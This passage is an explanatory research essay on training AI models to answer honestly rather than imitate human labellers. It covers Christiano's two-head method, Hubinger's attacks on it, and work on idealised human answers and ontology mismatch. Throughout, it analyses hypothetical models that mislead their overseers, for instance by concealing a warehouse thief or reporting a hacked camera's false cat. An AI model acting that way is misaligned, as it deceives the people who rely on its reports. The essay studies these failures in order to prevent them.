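Hubinger tested the method as a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender proposes a prior that machine learning could plausibly implement and a way to build the honest model. The attacker looks for a rival model that also fits the labels but computes something other than the intended answers, and that is more probable than the honest model under the same prior. The attacker may make any reasonable assumption about the world. For step 1, the defender succeeds even if the two models are equally probable.

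In the defender's construction, the first stage leaves only a "human-sized hole" in the world-model, and the second stage fills it with a model of a human. The discount for agreement must be at least as large as the number of bits needed to specify the extra map, f+. The discount depends mainly on the simplest human who would make the two maps agree, so the condition is that the honest map must take no more bits to specify than that human.

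In symbols, let K be the number of bits needed to specify something, H the correct model of a human, and W the world-model without it. Let h stand for any candidate human that might fill the hole. The two models then cost

mimicking: K(W) + K(f−) + K(H)

honest: K(W) + K(f−) + K(f+) + K(H) − min{K(h) : f+ = f− when h fills the hole}

Cancelling what the two lines share leaves the defender's condition:

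K(f+) ≤ min{K(h) : f+ = f− when h fills the hole}

The hope is that the two sides are about equal, because both consist mostly of the rules of language.

The minimum is an upper limit on the discount. If many different humans pass the test, agreement is less rare than an estimate based only on the simplest one would imply, and the discount is smaller. Christiano conjectured that the approximation is off by at most a constant factor, but Hubinger pointed out that they had not proved this or estimated how large the factor might be.

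### Dataset conditioning

Hubinger made the attacks easier to see by rewriting the two answer heads as one answer head and one check head. The check head outputs yes or no, and the second stage redraws until the check head outputs yes on the whole training set. The honest model uses the check to compare f+ with f−, but a rival model can use any other test, because the first stage determines what the check head computes. A model can therefore impose any condition on the second stage just by specifying it.

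Suppose every input in the training set splits into two parts, and the first part is enough to predict the second. The inputs might be overnight recordings from the warehouse, where the footage before 2 a.m. shows a thief loading a van and the footage after shows empty shelves. The rival's answer head contains the mimicking map. Its check head contains only one condition, that the world-model predict the second part of each recording from the first. The rival leaves the whole world-model to the second stage.

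Almost no random world-model passes this test, and any that does must represent vans, shelves and thieves correctly. The rival needs only one short rule to get all that knowledge. If requiring good predictions determines even a tenth of the trillion bits in Christiano's illustrative world-model, the rival saves 100 billion bits, compared with 10,000 for the honest model.

The defender can copy the trick by making the honest model's check require good predictions as well as agreement between the two maps, so that its world-model also takes few bits to specify. But a world-model that predicts recordings full of people probably already contains people who use language correctly, so it would pass the agreement test. Requiring agreement then rules out almost nothing further and saves almost no bits. The honest model still needs about 10,000 bits to specify f+, so its total is about that much higher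 than the rival's.

The attack works because the method lets the training data influence the prior. The procedure redraws until a check passes on the training set, which favours models that encode the data without penalising them for the extra information. Hubinger considered this essentially fatal to Christiano's original version, though he had a more promising fix for it than for most of the other problems.

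### The version without the dataset

In the repaired version, the check must pass on every possible input, and the procedure uses the training set only at the end, to select models that fit the labels. Hubinger thought developers could perhaps implement this check with an adversary, a second network that searches for inputs on which the check fails.

This blocks the simple form of the attack. On random noise, the first half of an input doesn't predict the second half, so even a perfect world-model would fail the rival's test. The rival would have to restrict the test to realistic inputs, which means specifying what makes an input realistic. Hubinger argued that this might take nearly as many bits as the world-model itself, and so save little or nothing, because knowing which recordings could really occur is close to knowing how the world works.

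Hubinger found one possible loophole in digital signatures. A signature is a code attached to a document that only the holder of a private key can produce, though anyone with the matching public key can verify it. If the training set contains a public key and documents signed with it, "has a valid signature" is a short rule that picks out text written by real people, and the rival can require good predictions on signed text alone. An adversary that has seen the training set can present those documents but can't forge new ones, so the rule favours world-models that understand the people who wrote them, including their language. Keeping the training set from the adversary closes the loophole, because the adversary then can't produce any signed text. But Hubinger feared that having to do this might make the whole scheme impossible to implement.

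Checking every input also creates a new difficulty, because people are sometimes wrong and so the honest and mimicking maps can't agree everywhere. One commenter asked whether a model built for someone who knows no German would have to answer "I don't know" when that person asks what a German phrase means. Hubinger replied that the maps only have to agree where the human understands what is going on. In the original version, the developer arranges this by choosing questions that people get right. The version without the dataset needs a built-in test, H_understands, which uses the model of the human to determine whether that human should be able to answer a given question.

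The test has to check whether the human should understand the question, not whether the human actually does. If it checked whether the human gets the answer right, it would only require the honest answer and the human's answer to agree wherever they already agree. Every possible human meets that requirement, however confused, so it would provide no discount.

### Humans with rocks for brains

The test H_understands depends on the model of the human, which the second stage chooses. The attacker can therefore choose a model of a human who understands nothing, whom Hubinger described as having rocks for brains. The test then returns "should not understand" for every question, so the two maps never have to agree and the check passes on every input.

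Such a human would give useless answers and couldn't fit the training set, so the finished model wouldn't contain one. The damage is to the discount, which depends on how hard the check is to pass. With H_understands in place, the defender's condition becomes

K(f+) + K(H_understands) ≤ min{K(h) : f+ = f− wherever h should understand}

and the human with rocks for brains is one of the candidates on the right-hand side.

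Suppose a human who understands nothing takes 50 bits to specify (an invented figure, not Hubinger's). At least one random human in about 2^50 then passes the check, so passing it offsets at most about 50 bits of the model's complexity. This restores almost the whole handicap on honesty. With Christiano's figures and a world-model of N bits, the two-headed model needs at least N + 10,950 bits, even if H_understands needs none, while the model that simply mimics people needs N + 1,000.

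Hubinger also constructed a variant that does fit the training set. It models people realistically when a question concerns people, and as understanding nothing otherwise. This saves the bits needed to describe their general beliefs about the world, so the distorted model is simpler than the intended one.

Hubinger called this problem essentially fatal to the version without the dataset. He described a "pick your poison" situation in which a developer who checks agreement on the training set is exposed to dataset conditioning, and one who checks it on all inputs is exposed to rocks for brains.

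Hubinger suggested defining the questions on which the maps must agree without consulting the model of the human. The check might cover all questions about "basic" facts about the world and no others. Inventing an ignorant human would then not help the second stage, because a wrong answer about whether the door is open would fail the check regardless of what the human knew. Hubinger didn't think it would be very difficult to specify "basic" briefly, but he didn't do it. The category would have to be broad enough that only a competent speaker gets everything in it right, or the discount would again be too small to offset the complexity of f+. It would also have to leave out questions on which people make predictable errors, such as the probability questions about the burglar alarm, because a realistic human would fail the check on those.

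### Problems with partial repairs

Hubinger left four other problems open, and he was more hopeful about some of them than others.

Bit-splitting concerns the assumption that a developer can put any piece of the model in either stage without increasing the penalty. The L2 penalty in Christiano's May post, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, violates this assumption. Hubinger found it suspect to let the defender assume the problem away. He suggested using networks that can grow during training, with a penalty proportional to their size, so that dividing a computation between the stages wouldn't change its penalty. He thought this change wouldn't be too difficult. It was unclear, though, whether real networks have a bias towards simplicity that behaves like any of these penalties.

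Defining H_understands is a problem even without rocks for brains. The defender assumed that a few bits are enough to specify what a human should understand, given a model of what that human does understand. Hubinger had no satisfactory definition, but he considered this the problem most likely to go away on its own, because it seemed to him that a simple definition ought to exist.

Composition generalises the problem that arose when the honest model's check included the rival's requirement for good predictions. Suppose a rival requires only that the world-model never contradict itself, so it can't imply both that the door stayed shut all night and that somebody walked through it. That requirement is short to state and rules out a great many random world-models. The honest model's check can include it too. But if consistent world-models already tend to contain people who use language correctly,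 the discounts for consistency and for agreement overlap, and the honest model can't get both in full.

The method breaks partly because the first stage has to specify f+, the honest map, before the second stage has produced a consistent world-model that might make f+ easier to specify. Hubinger proposed adding more stages, so that training produces consistency first and can then use it to specify f+. He hadn't worked this out in full, wasn't sure it would solve the problem, and warned that the conditions involved could be extremely difficult to implement in machine learning.

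Event avoidance is possible because people can choose to avoid some situations. Hubinger's example is a human living for a million years. Working out what such a person would say is complicated, and nothing in the training set depends on it. A rival can contain a slightly altered model of humans, in which they never choose to live that long. The honest and mimicking maps then don't have to agree about what a million-year-old would say, which saves bits. The rival fits every label but is wrong about what people might do. The same can happen with any event that is missing from the training set, easy for the modelled humans to avoid and complicated to describe.

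Christiano's proposal to hold the honest head fixed removes the incentive to simplify the world in this way, but he had no version of it in terms of random draws. Hubinger found one that keeps an older draw of the human model for whatever should stay fixed and uses a newer draw for the rest, so a change in the modelled humans gains no advantage from making the honest head's questions easier. He calculated that this gives the intended model a factor-of-two advantage over event avoidance, which might not be enough in severe cases. He suspected that repeating the procedure would raise the factor, but he hadn't done the analysis. One step also requires sampling uniformly from all possible models, which he thought was probably impossible with neural networks. He hoped that holding the head fixed during training would have the same effect, but had no strong argument that it would. The procedure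 also doesn't address the rocks-for-brains problem.

Attacks of this kind expose gaps in the argument for the method, but they don't show that gradient descent would find the rivals. Nobody has observed a network that saves bits by enforcing consistency on itself or by modelling people as having rocks for brains, and the analysis leaves out the step from priors to actual loss functions. The gaps still matter because the main case for the method was an argument that the bits balance, and a single rival that takes fewer bits than the honest model is enough to break that argument.

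The two collaborators drew rather different lessons. Hubinger was optimistic about looking for fundamentally new training procedures, because the range of possible ones seemed large and barely explored. In the comments on the post, a reader objected that open questions have no single honest answer. Christiano agreed that this needed a lot of thought but said that more urgent problems were "very likely to sink this entire family of approaches".

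In May he had told readers to expect a later post with a simpler algorithm and working code if the ideas proved important. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an implementation of the two-head method, even on a toy problem, or a revised version that overcomes Hubinger's two fatal objections. Whether a trained network would behave as predicted from the bit counts therefore remains untested.

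### Hiding information about humans

Both versions of the method allow the model to have a good picture of people but try to stop that picture from making mimicry easy. In June 2021, Christiano also considered a more direct approach in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. If a model has too little information about people, or about how its own training works, it can't easily predict what a labeller would say, and answering honestly may become the easier policy to learn.

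Withholding all information about humans from the model would work against the form of mimicry that the two-head method targets, because there would be no model of a human to reuse. But Christiano thought some information would inevitably leak, because the things people make show how they think and which concepts come naturally to them. A warehouse model trained on data without people in it can still infer a good deal about what the staff notice and overlook from the shelf labels, the alarm's control panel and the placement of the cameras. This information helps to predict the training labels, though the intended policy may have no use for it. Training might then produce something between honest answering and mimicry that uses it. Christiano thought moderate leakage might be harmless, but it would make him "quite uncomfortable".

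The labels are also a source of information about people, and the developer can't remove them. A model trained on people's answers learns a lot about how people see the world. Christiano thought it would learn enough to infer the labellers' world-model and answer from that, even if it had never seen a human in its other data.

His broader objection was to "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by keeping its design secret. The method would be safe only while a fixed set of facts stayed hidden from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. He did sometimes hope that the training process could become too complex for a model to predict, but by having other AI systems help produce the labels, which would become harder to predict as those systems improved. He compared this to keeping a cryptographic key secret, while hiding facts about humans is more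 like keeping the encryption method secret.

A reader pointed to designs in which an AI forgets a given fact however often someone tells it. To train such a system, an adversary would inspect the model's internal states and try to extract the forbidden facts, and the developer would train the model until the adversary failed. This test is informative only if the adversary doesn't already know the facts. The developer can easily ensure this for a random number by drawing a new one for each run and keeping it from the adversary, but doing the same for facts about human beings would mean repeating the whole of training in many worlds where human beings are different, which nobody can do.

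The developer could instead train the adversary to answer questions about people using the model's internal states. But the adversary would learn about people from that training, so its correct answers would no longer show that the model had the information. Giving the adversary little time or computing power would limit what it can learn, but would also make it easier for the model to store its knowledge of people in a form the adversary couldn't recognise.

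Christiano acknowledged that his specific arguments that honest answering is hard to train would not apply if information were hidden from the model. He said he might return to this approach if everything else failed, but he was not "nearly that desperate yet". He preferred methods that still work when the model understands both people and its own training.

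## Why human error makes the ideal hard to define

The idealised human answer keeps the labeller's prior, so a developer would need to know that prior even if their training method could reach any target they specified. The developer has only a set of answers, some of them wrong. For each wrong answer, they have to decide how much comes from the person's beliefs and how much from a mistake in reasoning.

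### Two labellers with the same answers

The labeller at the warehouse believes that break-ins happen on 1% of nights, but ignores this base rate and puts the chance of a break-in at 95% when the alarm rings and 5% when it is silent. A second labeller might reason perfectly but believe that break-ins happen on half of all nights. When the odds start out even, only the alarm's reliability matters, so the second labeller would also say 95% and 5%.

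| | Says when alarm rings | Says when silent | Idealised answer, ringing | Idealised answer, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 1%, ignores base rates | 95% | 5% | about 16% | about 0.05% |
| Believes 50%, reasons perfectly | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

A model that predicts one of them also predicts the other. To give their idealised answers, it would have to tell them apart, and it can't do that from what they say about the two nights.

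Milder errors cause the same problem. A labeller who says 50% when the alarm rings might believe that break-ins happen on 5% of nights and reason perfectly. Or they might believe that break-ins happen on about 0.3% of nights and give that base rate half the weight it deserves, measured in log odds. Either way they say about 0.3% when the alarm is silent, but the idealised answer to a ringing alarm is 50% in the first case and 5% in the second.

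Asking how often break-ins happen separates the two labellers only if people report the belief they actually reason from. The first labeller says 1% and the second says 50%. Suppose the first also says, correctly, that the alarm rings on about 6% of nights. Together with that labeller's earlier answers, a 95% chance of a break-in when the alarm rings and 5% when it doesn't, this implies break-ins on about 10% of nights, which contradicts the stated 1%. At least one of the answers must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Most people would blame the 95%, because they know that people often neglect base rates. That is a sensible guess, but it rests on knowledge about people in general and not on this labeller's answers.

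### A theorem about preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result of this kind about what people want. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI observes a person's behaviour and infers their preferences. Their setup has three ingredients:

- The policy π is what the person does in every possible situation.
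- The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it.
- The planner p turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases.

A planner p and a reward function R explain the person's behaviour π if p(R) = π. The AI in this setup already knows π perfectly, so observing the person further can't help it.

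By the theorem, for every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. Someone who eats an apple every day may therefore love apples, or may hate them and be very bad at avoiding them. An AI that acts on the wrong explanation can do a lot of damage. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

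Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't help here, though it is the usual way around such results and Christiano's method relies on it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such pair that explains the person's behaviour, π, can be used to compute π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. Several absurd pairs come within a few bits of that limit. In one, the person wants nothing and produces π regardless. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it. In a third, the person wants to do anything except what they do, and always picks the option they want least.

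There is also a mirror image of the sensible explanation, in which the person wants the opposite of everything they seem to want and fails at all of it. It takes only a few more bits than the sensible explanation, because it just reverses two signs. (All of this assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could rig a language to make any chosen explanation the shortest.)

The last step, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, is a conjecture. The argument is that a sensible explanation has to specify which behaviour counts as a bias and how strong the bias is. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. π includes this behaviour but not the verdict that it is a bias. People also disagree about such verdicts, both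 across and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an opposing argument. So whoever divides behaviour into wants and mistakes adds information of their own.

The theorem also applies to answers if the person's beliefs take the place of the reward function, and the procedure that turns beliefs and observations into answers takes the place of the planner. The proof still works because a procedure can ignore the beliefs. One of the absurd explanations, that every answer is exactly what the person believes at that moment, becomes tempting here. On that reading there are no mistakes to remove, and the idealised answer is the actual one. A training process that favours short descriptions does not favour a reading that separates out the errors, which is consistent with Evan Hubinger's point that dropping the errors from a copied reasoning procedure takes extra bits.

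People's answers offer some evidence of error that their actions don't. A perfect reasoner's answers must follow the rules of probability, so contradictory answers show that someone has made a mistake. A developer can also sometimes find out whether there was a break-in, whereas nobody can check a want against the facts. However, the facts show only that an answer was wrong, not why. That is enough for someone who wants the intended answer, because the model should report the break-in whatever caused the labeller's error. The idealised answer depends on the cause, because it keeps the person's false beliefs and removes only the faulty reasoning.

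Looking inside the reasoner might settle some cases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds a very strong hand and decides to call. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She makes the same decision either way, though with opposite beliefs and aims. If she were a program, a reader of the code could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from the opponent's behaviour, provided the variable names meant what they seemed to mean. To do the same for a human labeller, someone would first have to work out what the "variables" in a brain stand for.

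### Plus and quus

The intended answer doesn't depend on the labeller's prior, but it does depend on what the labeller's words mean, and a famous philosophical argument raises the same difficulty about meaning. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. When asked for 68 + 57, the person says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done fits both functions, so the sceptic asks what makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that agrees with what they meant all along.

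Kripke objects to defining what a person means by "plus" by the answers they are disposed to give, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry would say that 68 + 57 is 115, not 125. If people meant whatever function matched their dispositions, this person would be computing a different function flawlessly rather than adding badly.

The defender can appeal to idealised dispositions, meaning what the person would say with unlimited memory, attention and time. Kripke replies that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would say, and that they might go mad. The defender could stipulate that this person still follows the rule they meant by "plus", but that assumes there is already a fact about which rule they meant, which is what the idealisation was supposed to establish.

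Christiano's definition avoids part of this objection because it specifies the calculation, Bayesian updating, instead of relying on what a person with a bigger brain would say. But the prior and the function Answer still have to come from the real person, whose habits include the errors. If a labeller calls any night on which the alarm rings a "break-in", it is unclear whether they are using the word oddly or are mistaken about the warehouse.

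If Kripke's argument is sound, it applies to every use of language, so it isn't a particular objection to this training method. Yet children learn to add from a modest number of examples, because teacher and child both find addition more natural than rules like Kripke's "quus", which fits the same examples but gives different answers elsewhere. An AI that learns from human answers may need some of the same tendencies, which the answers alone can't guarantee.

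### Learning the biases from data

People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The practical question is how much a developer has to assume before an AI can learn the rest from data.

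Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people. Each moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One type planned perfectly, while the others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where a step would take them, or drawn to small rewards nearby (with or without foreseeing the temptation). Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. A neural network learned how a given type planned, and the researchers used it to infer which squares that type wanted to reach. They then computed the best route for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward it earned.

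For all their learning methods, the researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That isn't enough to identify the person's rewards, because someone who plans perfectly to maximise a reward acts the same as someone who tries to minimise its opposite. The researchers therefore tried two further assumptions. In one version, they knew the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, so the network could learn the person's biases from those and use them to interpret the rest. In the other, they knew none of the rewards but assumed that people are close to rational. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together.

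| Method | Share of maximum reward, average over the twelve types |
|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes rational planning with random noise | 79.7% |
| Network that learns the biases, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Network that learns the biases, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Network that learns the biases, no such starting point | 2.6% |
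| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 71.9% |

When the same kind of network did the planning, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But on all six noise-free types, the exact calculation did better than either successful learning method, even though its assumption was wrong for five of them. On the overconfident type, for example, it earned 97.5%, while the learning methods earned 82.1% and 86.7%. The researchers concluded that network planners' inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases. This conclusion fits the results for the noise-free types better than those for the noisy ones, where the exact calculation sometimes earned less than 9%.

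For an idealised answer, working out what people want matters more than predicting what they will do. The version of the network that did not assume near-rationality was better at prediction but almost useless for working out what people wanted. A developer who judged the versions by their predictions would therefore have chosen the wrong one. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the version without the assumption predicted 72.4% of their moves on new grids, against 63.6% for the version that started from a perfect planner, but the rewards it inferred earned 2.6% of the maximum, against 88.5%.

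These results date from 2019 and come from toy worlds with no real people. Better networks should shrink the planning error, but they can't remove the need for an assumption. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong, as Shah and colleagues admit, because people may use different rules of thumb in different areas. It looks especially doubtful for probability questions, since Johnson and Tubau report that the typical errors change with the format of the question.

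A wrong assumption about why people make mistakes can be worse than no assumption. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An AI that put this behaviour down to a weakness for short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

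If the developer knows how a person is biased, the person's mistakes can help show what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An AI that knows about the optimism can therefore learn which reward this person prefers, which it couldn't have learned from the rational person.

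### Which improvements to make

Even a developer who knows exactly what a labeller believes has to decide whether to idealise the labeller's inference, time or information. These choices can lead to different answers. For example, when an alarm with 95% accuracy rings, a labeller may wrongly think there is a 95% chance that the alarm is right. More time may not change the answer, because a labeller who makes this mistake will still say 95% after an hour. Perfect inference and extra information, such as a weather report, would each lower the figure, but by different amounts.

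Even with perfect inference, the ideal is hard to define, because the idealised human never forgets a relevant fact but keeps their starting beliefs, and some errors could count as either. The practitioners surveyed by Morgan and colleagues tended to greatly overestimate the chance of breast cancer before a test. Suppose one of them had read the published figure years ago and misremembered it. If their estimate counts as a belief, the idealised human keeps it, and their answer after a positive mammogram is also far too high. If it counts as a lapse of memory, the idealised human uses the published figure instead and gives a lower answer.

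Milder states of mind are even harder to classify. A reader of Hubinger's post on the two-head method asked how an honest model should treat the answers of a woman called Alice. Nobody would trust her answers while someone was blackmailing her, but it is less clear what to do if she is afraid, mildly anxious, unusually optimistic or slightly distracted. A model that predicts Alice gives the answer she would give in that state. A model that aims at something better needs a rule for when to use that answer and when to use the one she would give on an ordinary day. The reader thought this depended on whether her state was acceptable in the circumstances, but somebody has to judge that too, and their own state of mind may affect the judgment. Anxiety also isn't always a distortion, since Alice may be anxious because she has noticed a real problem.

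One way round this is to let people choose their own idealisation in small steps. In an appendix on how an AI could act on goals that people can't yet state, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person pick someone to defer to, by default themselves tomorrow. The person can judge whether this future self has eaten, slept and stayed safe. Whoever they pick then chooses a successor in the same way, and after many steps the last one judges what the AI should do. The researchers admit that small errors at each step could carry the process off course, but point out that people run this risk anyway, since their later opinions depend on what happens to them day by day.

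The conclusions a person reaches can depend on what they happen to experience along the way. Christiano and colleagues imagine that a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advert, and that five years later this person devotes their life to making paperclips, though nothing looked wrong at any point. As a safeguard, they propose considering all the other adverts the person might have seen. In nearly all of those histories, the person thinks making paperclips is a poor use of a life, so the AI should be suspicious of the one exception.

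But the conclusion people reach in most possible histories isn't always right. If people stay sane only in a particular atmosphere, most of the atmospheres they might have breathed would slowly drive them mad, and comparing histories would favour the conclusion they reach when mad. The researchers therefore add a presumption in favour of conditions like those humans are adapted to. This seems reasonable, but it is again a judgement about which conditions bring out a person's real views.

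The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the same problem for values in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). Different ways of idealising one person could lead to different attitudes, and he doubts that there is always a fact about which is right. At some point the person may have to choose. The problem is smaller for questions of fact, because evidence tends to bring different reasoners into agreement, and larger for questions about what is worth doing.

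### Questions with more than one honest answer

Some questions would stay open even if everyone agreed on the facts and on the idealisation. There are many right answers to "How should I go about designing a chair?", for example, but only one to "How many chairs are in this room?" The reader who raised the case of Alice divided honest answering into two jobs, finding out what is true and choosing which truths to mention. That choice depends on what the questioner cares about, already knows and takes for granted. To choose well, a model may need something very close to a prediction of the person, which the two-head method is designed to avoid.

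Hubinger replied that the training questions could all be narrow ones. Once a developer has a model that answers those honestly, they can ask it other questions. Christiano thought most problems of relevance could be handled once developers can get at what the model knows, for instance by having AI systems debate which answer is better while an honest model answers the factual points. The reader wasn't satisfied, because whoever picks the better answer also needs human values, and a model trained to pick might learn to predict a human judge. I think the reader is right that this moves the difficulty, but that the difficulty becomes less dangerous. If the model reports the thief when asked about the thief, a poor choice of what to mention first does limited harm.

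### What clear cases can rescue

Another reader, commenting on Christiano's May post, doubted that the phrase "the real answer" meant anything, since people set the questions and decide what counts as an answer. Christiano granted that nobody has a precise general definition of honest answering, but thought it was clearly different from imitating people, because people can be mistaken or deceived. His example was a model that says "No one entered the datacenter" when somebody had got in, taken over the drives that held the surveillance logs and erased every trace. The reader pointed out that "no one" is ambiguous and might reasonably leave out an authorised employee. The phrase can be read that way, but the model's statement would still be false, because the intruder wasn't an authorised employee.

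Christiano and colleagues turn this into a rule for research. They require that a model never give an answer it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. They have no formal definition of knowledge, so they list signs that together make a strong case that the model knows something. The question has to be about something definite in the world, with effects that people roughly understand. The two answers must differ widely. Some feature of the model's computation must also track the thing in question and improve the model's other work by doing so. People judge whether a case qualifies.

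They apply this to an AI that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields. When someone asks it whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago, it should say yes, because that explains why the chair looks the same. If someone has swapped the chair for a careful copy, it is plainly wrong to say the chair has been there all along. If someone has replaced it piece by piece, philosophers can argue about whether it is the same chair, but it is still wrong to say nothing has happened to it.

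The researchers also think that safety may only require an AI to get clear cases right, such as whether people are alive and healthy. If that becomes debatable, something has already gone wrong. An AI that keeps people alive and well leaves them time to settle the harder questions themselves.

These points help a good deal with the intended answer but much less with the idealised one. The disabled alarm at the warehouse is a clear case, and the lack of a definition of honesty does not excuse a model that hides the thief. Knowing every fact about the warehouse would settle whether a thief disabled the alarm, but it may not settle whether the labeller's 95% expresses a strange belief or a careless calculation, because that depends on facts about the labeller.

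To define the idealised answer, the developer has to add assumptions, and the safest is to fix the prior in advance. The test problem in the survey by Morgan and colleagues stated how common the disease was, so 95% was a mistake for anyone who accepted that figure. Few questions include such a figure. A guard with twenty years at the warehouse may say 95% because he neglects the base rate, or because he has learned on which kinds of night thieves tend to come. If the developer picks a prior for him, the model will learn what the developer thinks the guard ought to believe.

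## Why the idealised human can still be wrong

A model that gives exactly the idealised human answer would still miss the thief who disables the warehouse alarm, because the human's world-model doesn't include the thief's method. Christiano discussed this problem in June 2021, in the post where he defined HumanAnswer.

### Two maps from the AI's world to the human's

Christiano gave the AI a world-model of the same form as the human's and marked its parts with a prime. S′ is the range of stories the AI can consider, P′ is its prior over them, and O′ gives what the camera would record if a given story were true. The AI and the human watch the same video, so their observations are the same, but their stories can differ greatly. A human may think of a bag as holding five solid objects, while the AI represents the contents as small parts that join and separate. The AI may also sort plants without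 using the human's basic category "tree". Researchers call this difference in basic concepts an ontology mismatch.

The intended way to answer questions needs a map, c, from the AI's stories to the human's. It might group parts into objects, for example, or sort plants into trees and other things. Christiano then defined

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The AI first updates its own prior on the observation ω. Then c translates the remaining stories into human terms, and finally Answer turns the result into a reply.

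There is also an indirect route, which Christiano called c*. The AI takes one of its own stories, works out what the camera would show, and asks which human stories would explain that video:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

A model that translates in this way gives HumanAnswer.

The two maps agree as long as the camera can be trusted. Suppose, with invented figures, that a room has a cat in it on half of all days, and that on one day in 10,000 a hacker makes the camera show a cat while the room is empty. A human who knows both figures and sees a cat on the video puts the probability that it is real at 0.5 / 0.5001, or 99.98%. On an ordinary day when the video shows a cat, c and c* both lead to the reply that there is a cat. On the day of the hack, the AI notices traces in the video that look like random noise to the human. The map c then leads to the reply "the room is empty and somebody has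 hacked the camera", while c* still leads to the reply that there is a 99.98% chance of a cat.

This human at least knows that hackers exist, unlike the human at the warehouse, who has no concept of the thief's method.

### Why training might prefer the indirect route

HumanAnswer requires little beyond the two world-models, whereas IntendedAnswer also requires c, which may be very complicated, so a preference for simple models could favour HumanAnswer. Christiano's earlier worry was that copying people would take few bits because the model had to predict people anyway. Here, copying may take fewer bits than IntendedAnswer even if the model never has to predict a person.

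Christiano and colleagues illustrate the comparison with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. The AI tracks individual cells, while the imagined humans see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of a short list of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally.

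A model that reports honestly on these objects has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each one, and the length of that description grows in proportion to the number of cells. A model that copies the humans' reasoning needs only their rules about how objects behave, such as that an active region emits one of the diagonal movers on 2% of steps, and the length of that description grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, copying the humans may take fewer bits.

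The two-head method, in which an honest head offsets the bits needed to specify it by narrowing down the possible people, does not clearly help. Christiano compared two models. The good one specifies c and then fills in the people, which takes fewer bits because their answers must agree with the honest ones. The bad one leaves out c and fills in the human's world-model along with the people. It gets a similar reduction, and perhaps a further one because the human's world-model and the AI's must describe the same world. The two models share most other parts, so the comparison is roughly between the bits needed for c and the bits needed for the human's world-model after the reduction.

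Given the AI's world-model, choosing c more or less determines the human's world-model, so c is an indirect way of specifying it. Christiano saw no reason why this should be an efficient way to do so. People may have acquired their world-model by searching for simple stories that predict well. If so, a preference for simplicity would already specify that model in close to the fewest possible bits. He called the argument "kind of shaky" and allowed that c might turn out to be simple.

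### Information lost in translation

Even a perfect c loses information. If the AI's stories include bacteria and the human's don't, the translated story says only that Alice is sick and that sickness takes an unpredictable course. Christiano's more worrying example was a plan to build tiny machines that people have no concept of. In the translated story, people seem to be in control, but in fact the machines could easily overpower them, and computers made of such machines are steering events. Even a model that gives the intended answer might say yes when asked whether people are in control.

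Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem, but came to think it was probably tolerable. His main reason was that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand. Suppose the machines bias neural events so that people eventually choose to make paperclips. Each event looks random to people, but they can understand that a long series of these events all favoured paperclips. An AI that knows about the bias could report it without explaining the machines.

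The AI might look only a few weeks ahead, while the harm takes decades to appear. Christiano replied that an AI that causes such harm, or could prevent it, must be doing some abstract reasoning about the long term, and that people could ask about its conclusions in ordinary words. He also expected people who stay safe and keep thinking to learn about the machines eventually. His optimism depended on people remaining competitive with their AI in other respects, and he was not confident about it.

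Christiano and colleagues use a later example to show which explanations they would accept. Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. If tiny machines in his brain caused this, "chance" is still an acceptable explanation, because people didn't expect a better one. But if she asks for the capital of France and a machine in his brain computes "Paris", it is plainly wrong to say he answered from what he learned at school, because people have a definite explanation for that answer and here it is false.

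### Corrupted observations

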